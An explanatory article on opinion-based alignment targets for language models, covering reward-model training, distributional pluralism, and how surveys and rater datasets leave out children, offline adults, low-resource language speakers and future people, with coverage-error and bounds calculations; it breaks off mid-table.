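# Populations left out of opinion-based alignment targets

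## What is an opinion-based alignment target, and what does it need from people?

An opinion-based alignment target is a standard for an AI model's behaviour that developers take from what people say they think or prefer. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Usually, either users and paid raters judge a model's answers, or people answer survey questions and researchers compare the model's answers with theirs. Either way, the standard depends on who took part. Children, people who are offline or cannot read, speakers of languages with little digital text, and people not yet born contribute little or nothing to it.

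### Training on human feedback

A language model begins as a predictor of text. Developers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well across a very large body of writing. It can then continue any text but does not reliably give a helpful answer to a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the three stages that usually follow. First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer numerically. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version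 that imitated human writing.

One of the comparisons that Liu and colleagues use comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many different models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. The reward model treats such a choice as evidence about a hidden score r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

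P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to choose either response, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% of raters would choose A. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

This works well enough on questions of fact, but on contested questions it can exaggerate the majority's view. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% the other. The formula gives the first answer a lead of about 0.41 points, and the last stage of training rewards the model for favoring it. How strongly the model favors it depends on the strength of the penalty, which Liu and colleagues write as τ. If the earlier version gave the two answers equally often, then at τ = 1 the ideal model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the same split among raters leads it to give that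 answer about 98% of the time. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object to fitting a model to the average preference because it treats disagreement among people as noise.

Ordinary users supply feedback too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company's 25 April 2025 update used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. That signal includes no feedback from people who have never used ChatGPT.

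### Opinion polls as a yardstick

In 2023, researchers used data from pollsters, who had long known how to record disagreement. A pollster interviews a sample of a population, the people the results should describe. Those who answer are the respondents. Some kinds of people answer more readily than others, so the pollster gives each respondent a weight. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 10% of the respondents, each of its respondents counts double.

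*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares language models' answers with those of the American public on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the non-partisan Pew Research Center. For each question, it calculates the weighted share of respondents who chose each option. It then gives a model the same question, records the probability the model assigns to each option's letter as the next piece of text, and rescales those probabilities to add up to one. On most topics, the models tested agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change, and training on human feedback seemed to make the match worse.

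*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did the same across countries, with 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. One question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model, from the AI company Anthropic, gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States and 83.08% in Russia chose it.

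Santurkar and colleagues meant their dataset as a probe and warned against optimising models for it indiscriminately. They pointed out that an exact match with American opinion might not be desirable. A year later, Sorensen and colleagues were more favourable to optimisation, and others have since used shares of survey responses as training data.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues set out three options for what a model should do when people disagree. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers, or one answer that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from a perspective someone specifies, such as an ethical theory or a culture. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen group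 of people does. That group, whose answers define the target, is called the reference population.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, restate the scheme using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the model should lay out the views that people really hold, such as broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and no change. Under steerable pluralism, it should reason consistently from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, it should give each answer as often as the population does, so if half wants broad expansion, 30% wants exemptions and 20% wants no change, its answers should follow those proportions. Wu and Bodhwani's main addition is to separate the choice among these kinds of pluralism from the choice of whose answers define success,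 which could be those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. A claim that a model is pluralistic has a definite meaning only if it specifies both.

Leaving out a group causes a different problem under each form of pluralism. Under Overton pluralism, it matters if the missing people hold a view that nobody else voices. Under steerable pluralism, it matters when a user asks for the missing group's perspective and nobody has the evidence to check the result. Under distributional pluralism, the effect depends on how many people are missing, because everyone in the reference population counts toward the target, whether or not their view is unusual.

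Many opinion-based targets are not distributional. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it intends, and adopted some changes where the two differed. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected people's reasons for preferring one answer over another on contested prompts and turned them into explicit scoring rules. Neither approach requires a model to reproduce the percentage of people who hold each view. The effect of missing people is easiest to see in distributional targets, because they tie a model's behaviour most closely to those percentages.

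### The distributional target in symbols

Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is a question, y is one of its possible answers and g is the reference population. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y when g is the reference, and the right side is the share of people in g who give that answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model generates that opinion 70% of the time. The sign in the middle means "approximately equal". One reason not to require exact equality is that the right side is an estimate from a sample.

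A population's shares are an average of the shares within its groups, each group weighted by its size:

P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g · P_H(y | x, g)

The symbol Σ_g means "add up over all groups", and w_g is the fraction of the population that belongs to group g. The formula holds only if every person belongs to exactly one group. Adding the shares of women and Catholics, for instance, would count Catholic women twice.

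Suppose that half of a country lives in towns and half in the countryside. On some yes/no question, 80% of townspeople answer yes and 20% of country people do. The national share of yes is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Now take a model that answers yes 90% of the time. One common score for the mismatch is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences over all the answers:

TV = ½ (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4

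The score runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for no overlap. A score of 0.4 means that 40% of the model's answers would have to change from yes to no to match the country's shares of yes and no answers.

A model can get a perfect national score and still badly misrepresent each group, as Wu and Bodhwani show with these same group shares. A hypothetical second model swaps the groups, answering yes 20% of the time when asked to speak for the towns and 80% of the time for the countryside. Its national share is 0.5, so its distance from the country as a whole is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

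The weights in the formula can come from a census or other official statistics, but a group's shares can come directly only from its members' answers. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes its weights from public demographic data and uses a language model to guess the opinions. So we can know how large a group is without any record of what its members think. In the example, a survey that interviews only townspeople leaves the second term of the sum blank, however many of them it interviews.

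Total variation distance is a flawed score for surveys because it ignores the order of the answer options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that everyone answers with "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same score as one that always answers "not at all", although the first is closer. They therefore number the options in order and use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how much probability has to move, and by how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other.

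Developers can also train a model directly on the shares. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, gave models a question and a description of a group, such as people living in the American South, and penalised any departure from that group's recorded shares. For the largest model they tested, the average Wasserstein distance on questions outside the training set fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training. Two samples of people from the same survey differ by about 0.031, so a gap remained. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that training improved even a very small model on unseen questions, from 0.22 to 0.13, though success on one topic carried over only to related topics. These results show that developers can approach a distributional target in practice, but they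 measure only distance to the recorded shares, not how well a model represents people whom the survey never recorded.

### What the target takes for granted

Anyone who sets a distributional target first needs to name a population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers should be the target for a general product like ChatGPT but leave the question open, and no amount of data can settle it. "The people of Kenya" might mean the adults now living there, everyone now living there, or everyone who will live there during this century, and a survey of adults gives better evidence about some of these groups than others.

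The people in that population must also be reachable. Survey researchers draw their samples from a sampling frame, the list or procedure that gives people a chance of selection. Coverage is the part of the reference population that a survey or dataset could have reached, and the missing share is the fraction it does not cover. Interviewing more people from the same frame makes the estimate for the covered part more precise but does not reduce the missing share. Weighting does not help either if no member of a group has answered, because there are no answers to weight.

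People must also be able to understand the question. Wu and Bodhwani note that wording and the order of the options affect the recorded share of people choosing each answer, and that a difference between countries may be an artefact of translation. When Durmus and colleagues asked the model their questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, they had the model translate them and native speakers on their team check the translations. That check is harder to arrange for a low-resource language, one with little digital text, speech or annotated data for building and testing models. The options matter as much as the wording, because respondents cannot choose a view that the survey's designers left out.

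Finally, people must have an answer. Santurkar and colleagues drop the "refused" option before they compute their distance and compare refusals separately. This is reasonable for their purpose, but if a third of a group declines to answer, the other two thirds determine the group's answer shares. People without an answer can still have something at stake. An interest here means whatever makes a person's life go better or worse, whether or not the person has an opinion about it. A baby has an interest in vaccination but no view on it. That interest can affect the target only through a proxy, meaning a person, body or model that answers on behalf of someone who does not.

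Four groups fail one or more of these conditions. Adults who are offline or cannot read hold opinions, but an online or written questionnaire does not reach them. Speakers of low-resource languages may be reachable, but the question may not have been translated into their language. Which conditions children fail depends on their age. A teenager may have a firm answer but be outside the sampling frame, while an infant has no answer to give. People not yet born hold no opinions, and no method can reach them. One of the Pew questions that Jo prints asks what priority the US government should give to education spending in order to improve life for future generations. 53.8% of respondents called it a top priority, but the survey could not include anyone not yet born.

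## Who is missing from the surveys and from the users' feedback?

Survey organisers and the builders of chatbot-rating datasets decide in advance how old participants must be, how to reach them and which languages to use. They usually publish these decisions, so readers can check whether each source could have included children, adults who are offline or cannot read, speakers of low-resource languages and people not yet born.

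### The surveys

The World Values Survey, an academic project that has polled people about their values since 1981, has unusually explicit rules about whom it covers. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 in 64 countries and territories, counting Great Britain and Northern Ireland separately. In each, it targeted everyone aged 18 or over who had lived there in a private household for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. Countries where people vote at 16 or 17 could lower the minimum age to match, and there was no upper limit. The age limit excludes nearly everyone under 18, including those an interviewer could easily have spoken to. The household requirement also excludes adults living in prisons, barracks and care homes.

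In most of these countries, an interviewer questioned people face to face and recorded their answers on paper or on a computer. Interviews can reach two of the missing groups, people who have never used the internet and people who cannot read. Canada and the Netherlands, however, used only web questionnaires, Australia used the web and the post, and the United States used the web and the telephone. Great Britain, Northern Ireland, Hong Kong and Malaysia mixed several methods.

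Language is a bigger obstacle. Each national team had to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the country's people speak. In a country of 100 million people, a language with 12 million speakers falls below that threshold. Its speakers still belong to the target population, which is defined regardless of language, but interviewers can question only those who also speak one of the larger languages. Because the threshold applies to each language separately, five languages of that size could together leave out up to 60% of the country, not counting people who can also answer in a larger one.

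Even when the survey reaches a small group, it may include too few of its members to measure the group's opinions. Most countries need a sample as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people, though the requirement is 1,000 for countries of under two million and 1,500 for the largest and most diverse. That is enough to estimate a national percentage, but a group that makes up 2% of the population contributes only about 24 of the 1,200 respondents. If those 24 split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Their answers count toward the national figure but reveal little about what the group itself thinks.

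Whole countries can be missing too. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey did not include India, and in sub-Saharan Africa it covered only Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page reports that the survey covers over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, but that total combines every wave since 1981. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026.

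Language model tests built from surveys have the same limits. OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' dataset of Pew questions, uses answers from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults who respond online in English or Spanish. Pew has supplied tablets and internet connections to panel members who had none, so Americans without internet access can take part, but a written questionnaire is still a barrier for people who cannot read.

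Pew's international polls, one of the two sources of Durmus and colleagues' GlobalOpinionQA dataset, also include only adults. The dataset gives one set of percentages per country for each question. The percentages alone do not show whether people answered web questionnaires or doorstep interviews, and the method may differ even between neighbouring countries.

### Paid raters

People who rate chatbots' answers come from a narrower group than people who answer surveys. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers over 18 through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for money. They earned £9 an hour and spent about 70 minutes on average answering a survey, then chatting with language models on subjects they chose and scoring the replies. Only 10% had no familiarity with language models.

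Prolific's workers outside the United States and Britain are mostly in Europe and North America, so Kirk and colleagues ran studies in 33 further countries and set quotas to give each world region a similar weight. Their participants were born in 75 countries, but the team reports that the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

Two parts of PRISM, the samples from Britain and the United States, are labelled "census-representative", which means only that they roughly match simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. They cannot match the census on internet use or literacy, because everyone in them has a Prolific account. A 70-year-old who does paid tasks online therefore represents all 70-year-olds, including those who have never owned a computer.

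Participants in a dataset like this write their own prompts, so people left out of the sample are missing from the questions as well as the ratings. Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics. Participants' identities had some influence on the topics they raised, although every topic drew a varied group. That comparison covers only English-speaking adults with internet access, so it doesn't show what a nine-year-old or a herder without a phone would want to ask.

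*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, describes a much larger collection, the Community Alignment Dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Anthropic's HH, an older and widely used dataset, has 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people, 28 of whom made most of them.

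The Meta team wanted its annotators, the people who choose between answers, to mirror each country's existing users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity. This target was narrower than the public because it excluded offline adults, and its youngest age band begins at 18.

Even this modest target was hard to meet, although the pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by live video call, and they made up 4% of the annotators in India and 8% in France. Education was the hardest trait to balance. About 82% of the Indian annotators had at least a post-secondary qualification. After a second round of recruitment aimed at the gaps, the team selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but gave up on balancing education.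 They warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

The 66% figure does not show that the study excluded people who knew no English. Annotators compared answers in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, but they had to follow instructions and explain their choices in English so that the recruitment company could check the quality of their work. A Hindi speaker who knew no English could not contribute to the Hindi data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent populations where nobody speaks English.

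Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, reanalysed what PRISM's participants had written about how an AI should behave. They agree that feedback data often come from unrepresentative groups such as crowdworkers, tech workers and students, but they call finding better samples "relatively straightforward" compared with deciding what a model should align to and learning it from simple comparisons. Sampling may raise no deep puzzle, but the Meta team's experience suggests it is hard in practice. They had money, a professional recruiter and a second attempt, and they still missed targets that covered only people who already used AI.

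People can also be included while their views are left out. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey through the polling company YouGov, with 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries, this time also matched on education and region. Respondents chose between replies to everyday prompts. Some replies leaned towards religion and tradition, others towards secular views. Some stressed economic and physical security, which the researchers call survival values, and others personal autonomy. Preferences varied widely in every country.

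The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading language models. In English, the models almost always leaned towards secular views and autonomy, and their replies matched only 41% of the respondents' preferences. When a model produced four replies to the same prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and survival values in 30%. Raters who want such a reply cannot choose it when the set lacks one. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%, and Community Alignment used this method. However, it helps only the people who see the replies and take part.

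### Volunteers and website visitors

Unpaid volunteers wrote and rated the conversations in OpenAssistant, an open dataset from 2023. Zhang and colleagues describe the dataset as predominantly English and Spanish and count it among those with unrepresentative annotators.

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's public website of the same name, where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Visitors need no account and only have to tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. Between its launch in October 2024 and February 2026, the website collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the data are in French, 8.5% in English and 0.1% in Arabic.

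Compar:IA has no age barrier, and schools and universities use it widely. Its operators expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through PIX, a national platform for teaching digital skills. It is the only source here in which many people under 18 have probably voted. But the operators collect no ages, so nobody can tell how many minors voted or whether they voted differently from adults, and the operators cannot weight the votes as a pollster would. Termignon and colleagues expect their users to lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and outreach through schools reinforces that.

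The starkest figures on language come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors also compare two anonymous models. Its operators released a million conversations as LMSYS-Chat-1M, and *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited 600 of them. English accounted for 76.3% of the sample and Chinese for 1.8%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared in one conversation each.

Zahra and colleagues compare these shares with the languages of the world's internet users, of whom they put English speakers at 25.9% and Arabic speakers at 5.2%. At that rate, about 31 of the 600 conversations would have been in Arabic. Only one was, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

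The audit credits its baseline to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, but ITU's headline figures break users down by sex, age, place and income rather than by language, so the baseline may be rough. People also don't always write prompts in their own language. Many Hindi speakers write to chatbots in English, perhaps because the chatbots answer better in English. The audit is therefore stronger evidence about which languages the logs contain than for its claim that the rankings reflect the tastes of "English-speaking early adopters".

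The logs that matter most for commercial products are private. Termignon and colleagues think that AI companies probably hold large amounts of feedback in many languages, which outsiders cannot inspect. The clicks that OpenAI has used as a reward signal may come from a broader or narrower group of people than public logs do.

### How many people are out of reach

ITU estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and that 2 billion do not. In the breakdown reported by IT-Online (2026), a technology news site, 93% of people in high-income countries are online, against 32% in low-income countries. The figure is 82% in towns and cities and 63% in the countryside, and 79% for men and 74% for women.

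These percentages limit how many people any online method can reach. In a typical low-income country, even a perfect online survey would miss at least 68% of people, before anyone refused to answer or turned out to be too young. In a typical high-income country, it would miss at least 7%. The web questionnaires in Canada and the Netherlands are therefore less of a concern, since the World Values Survey relied on the web alone only where few people are offline. Feedback datasets lack this safeguard because they use the same method everywhere. The people they miss are more often rural and more often women than the people they reach.

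Lack of signal explains only a small part of why 2 billion people are offline. About 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, which leaves around 250 million who do not. Price is another obstacle. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income per person at the global median, but 6.1% in the least developed countries. ITU counts people as online if they use the internet for any purpose, and most of them have never rated a chatbot's answer, so the number of people whose feedback is missing is far larger than 2 billion.

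Children are the largest missing group among people now alive. The United Nations estimates that roughly 2.4 billion people are under 18. If the reference population is everyone alive, a flawless survey of the adults in every country would still have a missing share of nearly 30%. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, estimates that roughly 750 million people aged 15 and over cannot read and write.

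Adding these numbers together would count some people more than once, because many of the people who are offline are children, and many adults who cannot read are offline too. Speakers of low-resource languages are even harder to count, because they are left out only if they know no second language that the survey or website uses, and a list of mother tongues doesn't include second languages.

### Four causes of absence

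People are missing from these sources for four reasons. One is that a rule excludes them. PRISM and the World Values Survey both have age limits, which their organisers could change. The World Values Survey already admits 16-year-olds in countries where they can vote, an exception based on political status rather than on whether someone can understand the questions. One reason for age limits is that participants have to give informed consent, which is harder to obtain from a child.

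Some people are left out because they lack access. A woman in a village without affordable internet is allowed to rate chatbots but has no way to do it. Language excludes others, as it did the Hindi speakers without English. People who do not exist yet cannot be included by changing the rules, providing access or translating.

Several barriers can exclude the same person, so removing one helps only the people who face no others. For example, a twelve-year-old girl whose family has no internet and speaks a language that 5% of her country speaks would still be missing from PRISM if Prolific dropped its age limit, because she is offline. If someone then gave her a phone, she would still face a questionnaire in English.

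Which adults a source misses depends mostly on whether it sends interviewers or relies on people to log on. Surveys with face-to-face interviews are expensive, but they can reach many adults who are offline or cannot read. None of the feedback datasets uses such interviews. Yet human feedback is a standard part of training models, while developers have mostly used the surveys to test them. The feedback data therefore do more to shape what a chatbot says, even though they reach a narrower range of people.

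| Source | People under 18 | Adults who are offline or cannot read | Speakers of low-resource languages | People not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, seventh wave | Only at 16 or 17, where that is the voting age | Yes in most countries, through interviewers; offline adults missing where the survey was web-only | If 15% of the country speaks the language, or if they also speak a larger one | No |
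| OpinionQA | No | Offline adults yes, with equipment from Pew; adults who cannot read, hardly | Only if they can answer in English or Spanish | No |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Hardly any | Yes in many countries, depending on the method | Only where the original survey used a language they speak | No |
| PRISM | No | No | Only if they speak English | No |
| Community Alignment | No | No | Only if they speak English, plus French, Italian or Portuguese in France, Italy or Brazil | No |
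| OpenAssistant | Unknown | No | Few; mostly English and Spanish | No |
| compar:IA | Probably, through schools, but without recorded ages | No | Few; about 89% French | No |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Unknown | No | Few; about 76% English in the 2026 audit | No |

A "yes" in the table means only that a source could have reached such people. Some will have been out when the interviewer called, and others will have refused.

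A child born in 2027 could first take part in the World Values Survey in 2045, or in 2043 in a country where 16-year-olds vote. By then, developers will have long since trained today's models on the answers of people who are adults now.

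## How far can the missing people move the target?

Suppose a government asks the country's adults whether it should move benefit applications online. An online survey reaches 70% of them, and 60% of those say yes. The other 30% never use the internet. If someone had asked them, 40% would have said yes. A developer takes the survey as the target and trains a model until it says yes exactly 60% of the time. The share of yes among all adults, however, is

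0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

so a model that matches the survey perfectly is 6 points off. The example is invented, but a missing share of 30% is realistic. Children make up about that fraction of the world's people.

### The coverage error

Write m for the missing share, C for the share of yes among the people the survey covers, and U for the share among the missing. The share in the whole population, T, is the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

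T = (1 − m) × C + m × U

Subtracting T from C gives the coverage error, the amount by which the survey's figure is too high or too low:

C − T = C − (1 − m) × C − m × U = m × (C − U)

The error is the missing share times the gap between the covered and missing groups. In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. For a question with several possible answers, the same formula holds for each answer, so the total variation distance between the survey's shares and the population's shares is the missing share times the total variation distance between the two groups. The distance between the groups is at most 1, so the error is never larger than the missing share.

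If a survey leaves out everyone who speaks a language used by 2% of the country, the omission can move its national figures by at most 2 percentage points, even if those speakers disagree with everyone else on every question. This limit is reassuring for a developer who cares only about the national figures, but it is bad for small groups, because a model can score almost perfectly on a distributional target that contains none of their opinions.

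The error can also grow during training when developers reward the answers that raters prefer. With the weak penalty that turns a 60–40 split among raters into 98% for the majority's answer, the true split of 54–46 would give about 83%. Leaving these people out therefore shifts the measured opinion by 6 points but the model's behaviour by 15.

### Bounds that assume nothing

To use the formula, a developer needs U, and U is the number nobody has. In 1989 the economist Charles Manski pointed out that the data still limit the answer, because U has to lie between 0 and 1. If none of the missing people would say yes, the true share in the example is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If all of them would, it is 42% + 30% = 72%. In general, the true share lies between

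(1 − m) × C and (1 − m) × C + m

The interval is always m wide. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies these bounds to people who refuse to answer a pollster, whose answers are missing just like those of people a survey cannot reach. If nothing is known about how the missing people would answer, the interval can't be narrowed by interviewing more of the people the survey can reach or by weighting by age or education, because the share of missing people who would say yes could still be anything from 0 to 100% within each age group. Weighting up even a few respondents from the missing group can narrow it, because they supply some of the group's answers.

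A yes majority in the survey is certain to hold in the whole population only if (1 − m) × C is above one half. With 30% missing, more than 71% of those surveyed must say yes. Once half the population is missing, even a unanimous survey cannot establish which side has the majority. In a typical low-income country, where 68% of people are offline, a unanimous yes in an online survey would mean that the true share is anywhere between 32% and 100%. Counting people not yet born could push the missing share close to 100% and make the bounds too wide to be informative.

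Dominitz and Manski's own example is nearly as extreme. In the summer of 2024, the *New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 American voters for a poll, and 1,532 took part. Among those who chose one of the two main presidential candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. The newspaper gave a margin of error of 2.8 points, which covers only random sampling error. Because the response rate was 1.4%, Trump's true share could have been anywhere from under 1% to over 99% without assumptions about the people who did not take part.

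The bounds are harder to dismiss for surveys of people's values than for election polls, which nobody believes are as uninformative as the bounds imply. Pollsters can compare their polls with election results and learn how far non-respondents tend to differ, but researchers who survey values have no such result to check against.

A developer can narrow the interval by assuming something about the missing people. Dominitz and Manski suggest that about two-thirds of American voters identify with a party, split roughly evenly between Democrats and Republicans, so it may be reasonable to assume that between 30% and 70% of the non-respondents preferred Trump. The largest possible error then falls from 49.3 to 19.7 points. In the benefits example, the same assumption about offline people gives an interval of 51% to 63%.

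A developer might make the stronger assumption that the share of offline people who would say yes is within 10 points of the online share. The interval then shrinks to between 57% and 63%, which excludes the true share of 54%. The interval is narrower only because of the added assumption, which is false, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the survey.

### Four treatments of the missing share

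A developer who knows that people are missing can drop them, fill in answers for them, report an interval, or leave them out of the percentages and protect them by a separate rule. These choices lead to different targets on the benefits question. The table includes two ways of filling in answers, one using proxies who say yes 55% of the time and one using an even split for everyone missing.

| Treatment | Target for "yes" | Error when the true share is 54% | Largest possible error |
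|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the missing and rescale | 60% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Fill in proxy answers, 55% yes | 58.5% | 4.5 points | 16.5 points |
| Fill in an even split, 50% yes | 57% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Report an interval | 42% to 72% | None: the interval contains 54% | None |
| Protect the group by a separate constraint | 60%, for online adults only | None for online adults; 6 points for the whole country | Not applicable: the target leaves the missing out |

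Dropping the missing people and rescaling means calculating percentages only among those who answered. This is the easiest choice, but the result is correct for the whole population only if the missing people would have answered as the others did. Anyone who presents it as the country's view is making that assumption, though the method can look neutral because the developer adds nothing to the data.

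Researchers sometimes have little choice about leaving a group out. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested OpinionGPT, a language model with eleven add-ons, each trained on online posts by one group of people. They compared ten of the add-ons with the matching groups' answers in the World Values Survey. They left out the eleventh, for teenagers, because the survey data did not represent that age group.

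Filling in proxy answers replaces U with the share of yes among the proxies, Q. The target becomes (1 − m) × C + m × Q. Subtracting the true share T leaves an error of m × (Q − U), compared with m × (C − U) for dropping the missing. The missing share is the same in both, so proxies improve the target when

|Q − U| < |C − U|

that is, when the proxies' error about the missing people is smaller than the gap between the covered and the missing group. In the example the gap is 20 points, so any proxy share between 20% and 60% helps. Proxies who say yes 55% of the time misjudge offline people by 15 points and still bring the target closer to the truth. Proxies who overshoot and say yes only 10% of the time would put the target at 45%, 9 points off and worse than no proxies at all.

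This is a low standard, but checking whether proxies meet it requires some answers from the missing people themselves. A developer could get those from offline adults with a small face-to-face survey, but infants can't answer one. Passing the test on one question is also weak evidence of passing it on another, because both the gap and the proxies' error vary by question.

Adding proxies for only one of several missing groups can move the target further from the true figure, even if the proxies are perfect. Suppose that 60% of the people surveyed say yes and two groups are missing, each 15% of the population. In one, 40% would say yes, and in the other, 80%. These differences cancel out, so the true share is also 60%. If a developer now adds perfect proxies for the first group alone, with 15% of the weight, the target falls to 57%. This could happen to a developer who includes offline adults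 but not children. The change may still be worth making because the first group's views now count, even though the target is further from the national figure.

A developer who knows nothing about the missing people can assume their opinions split evenly, which puts the target at the middle of the interval. Dominitz and Manski show that this minimizes the largest possible error, and they recommend it to pollsters who know nothing about non-respondents. The assumption suits close contests better than questions on which people mostly agree. If 98% of those surveyed agree with a statement and 30% of the population is missing, an even split gives a target of 83.6%, and the model would express a lot of disagreement that may not exist.

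Reporting an interval avoids guessing how the missing people would have answered. Manski (2016) notes in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* that government agencies commonly publish single figures and treat non-response as random within groups, and he reviews ways to calculate intervals without that assumption. An interval is awkward as a training target because a model has to say yes some definite fraction of the time, but an evaluator could use it as a test, passing any model that says yes between 42% and 72% of the time and measuring how far other models fall outside that range. A model that says yes 90% of the time would miss by 18 points. Models at 45% and 70% would both pass, so the test would catch only large errors.

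A developer can protect the missing people with a separate constraint instead of counting them in the percentages. The developer states that the target describes only online adults, then adds a rule that applies whatever the percentages are. In the example, the model could still say yes 60% of the time, but each time it would have to add that people without internet access need another way to apply. Constitutions similarly protect some rights from being overridden by a majority vote.

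Such a rule protects an interest and makes no claim about opinion, so people can write it without knowing how many offline people would say yes. But someone has to identify the interest and decide how much protection it deserves. Paper forms cost money, and no survey of online adults can show how much of that cost is justified. The coverage error formula can't show this either, because it measures only how far an estimate is from a share of answers.

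### Measured differences between online and offline people

Researchers have measured the gap for offline adults by surveying them by post, by telephone or at the door and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) uses American Trends Panel data from 2014 and 2015, when most members answered online and the rest, about 18% after weighting, usually answered by post. Pew calculated 406 results for the whole panel and again for the online members alone, weighting both versions to match all US adults. The two figures differed by one percentage point or less in 279 results. Only nine differed by 5 points or more, and all nine concerned the use of the internet or digital technology. For example, the estimate for daily internet use was 82% among online members and 69% for the full panel.

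Differences of 3 or 4 points appeared in questions about political knowledge, savings and bank accounts, passports, and health problems. Political preferences differed very little, even in groups that use the internet less. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone building a target from American political opinions.

Offline people's answers differed from online people's by more than the small errors. By the formula, when 18% of people are missing, an error of 1 point corresponds to a gap of 5 or 6 points between the groups, and an error of 3 points to a gap of about 17. The errors were larger among people aged 65 and over, more of whom were missing. Online members of that age group were 10 points more likely than the full group to feel very safe walking in their neighbourhood after dark, and their interest in reading the Bible was 10 points lower. Adults under 30 showed no such differences.

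The people who answered by post were also easier to reach than many who are missing elsewhere. They had agreed to join a panel and could fill in a written questionnaire in most waves. A little under half used the internet but had not joined online. Pew's comparison is therefore weak evidence about people who cannot read.

In *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020) had a much larger sample and better access to people who don't use the internet, because their data came from telephone interviews. They used 402,578 responses to a 2017 health survey of US adults, of whom 15% had not used the internet in the past 30 days, and calculated what the survey would have found if only internet users had taken part.

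| Measure | Online | Offline | Missing share | Error of an online-only figure |
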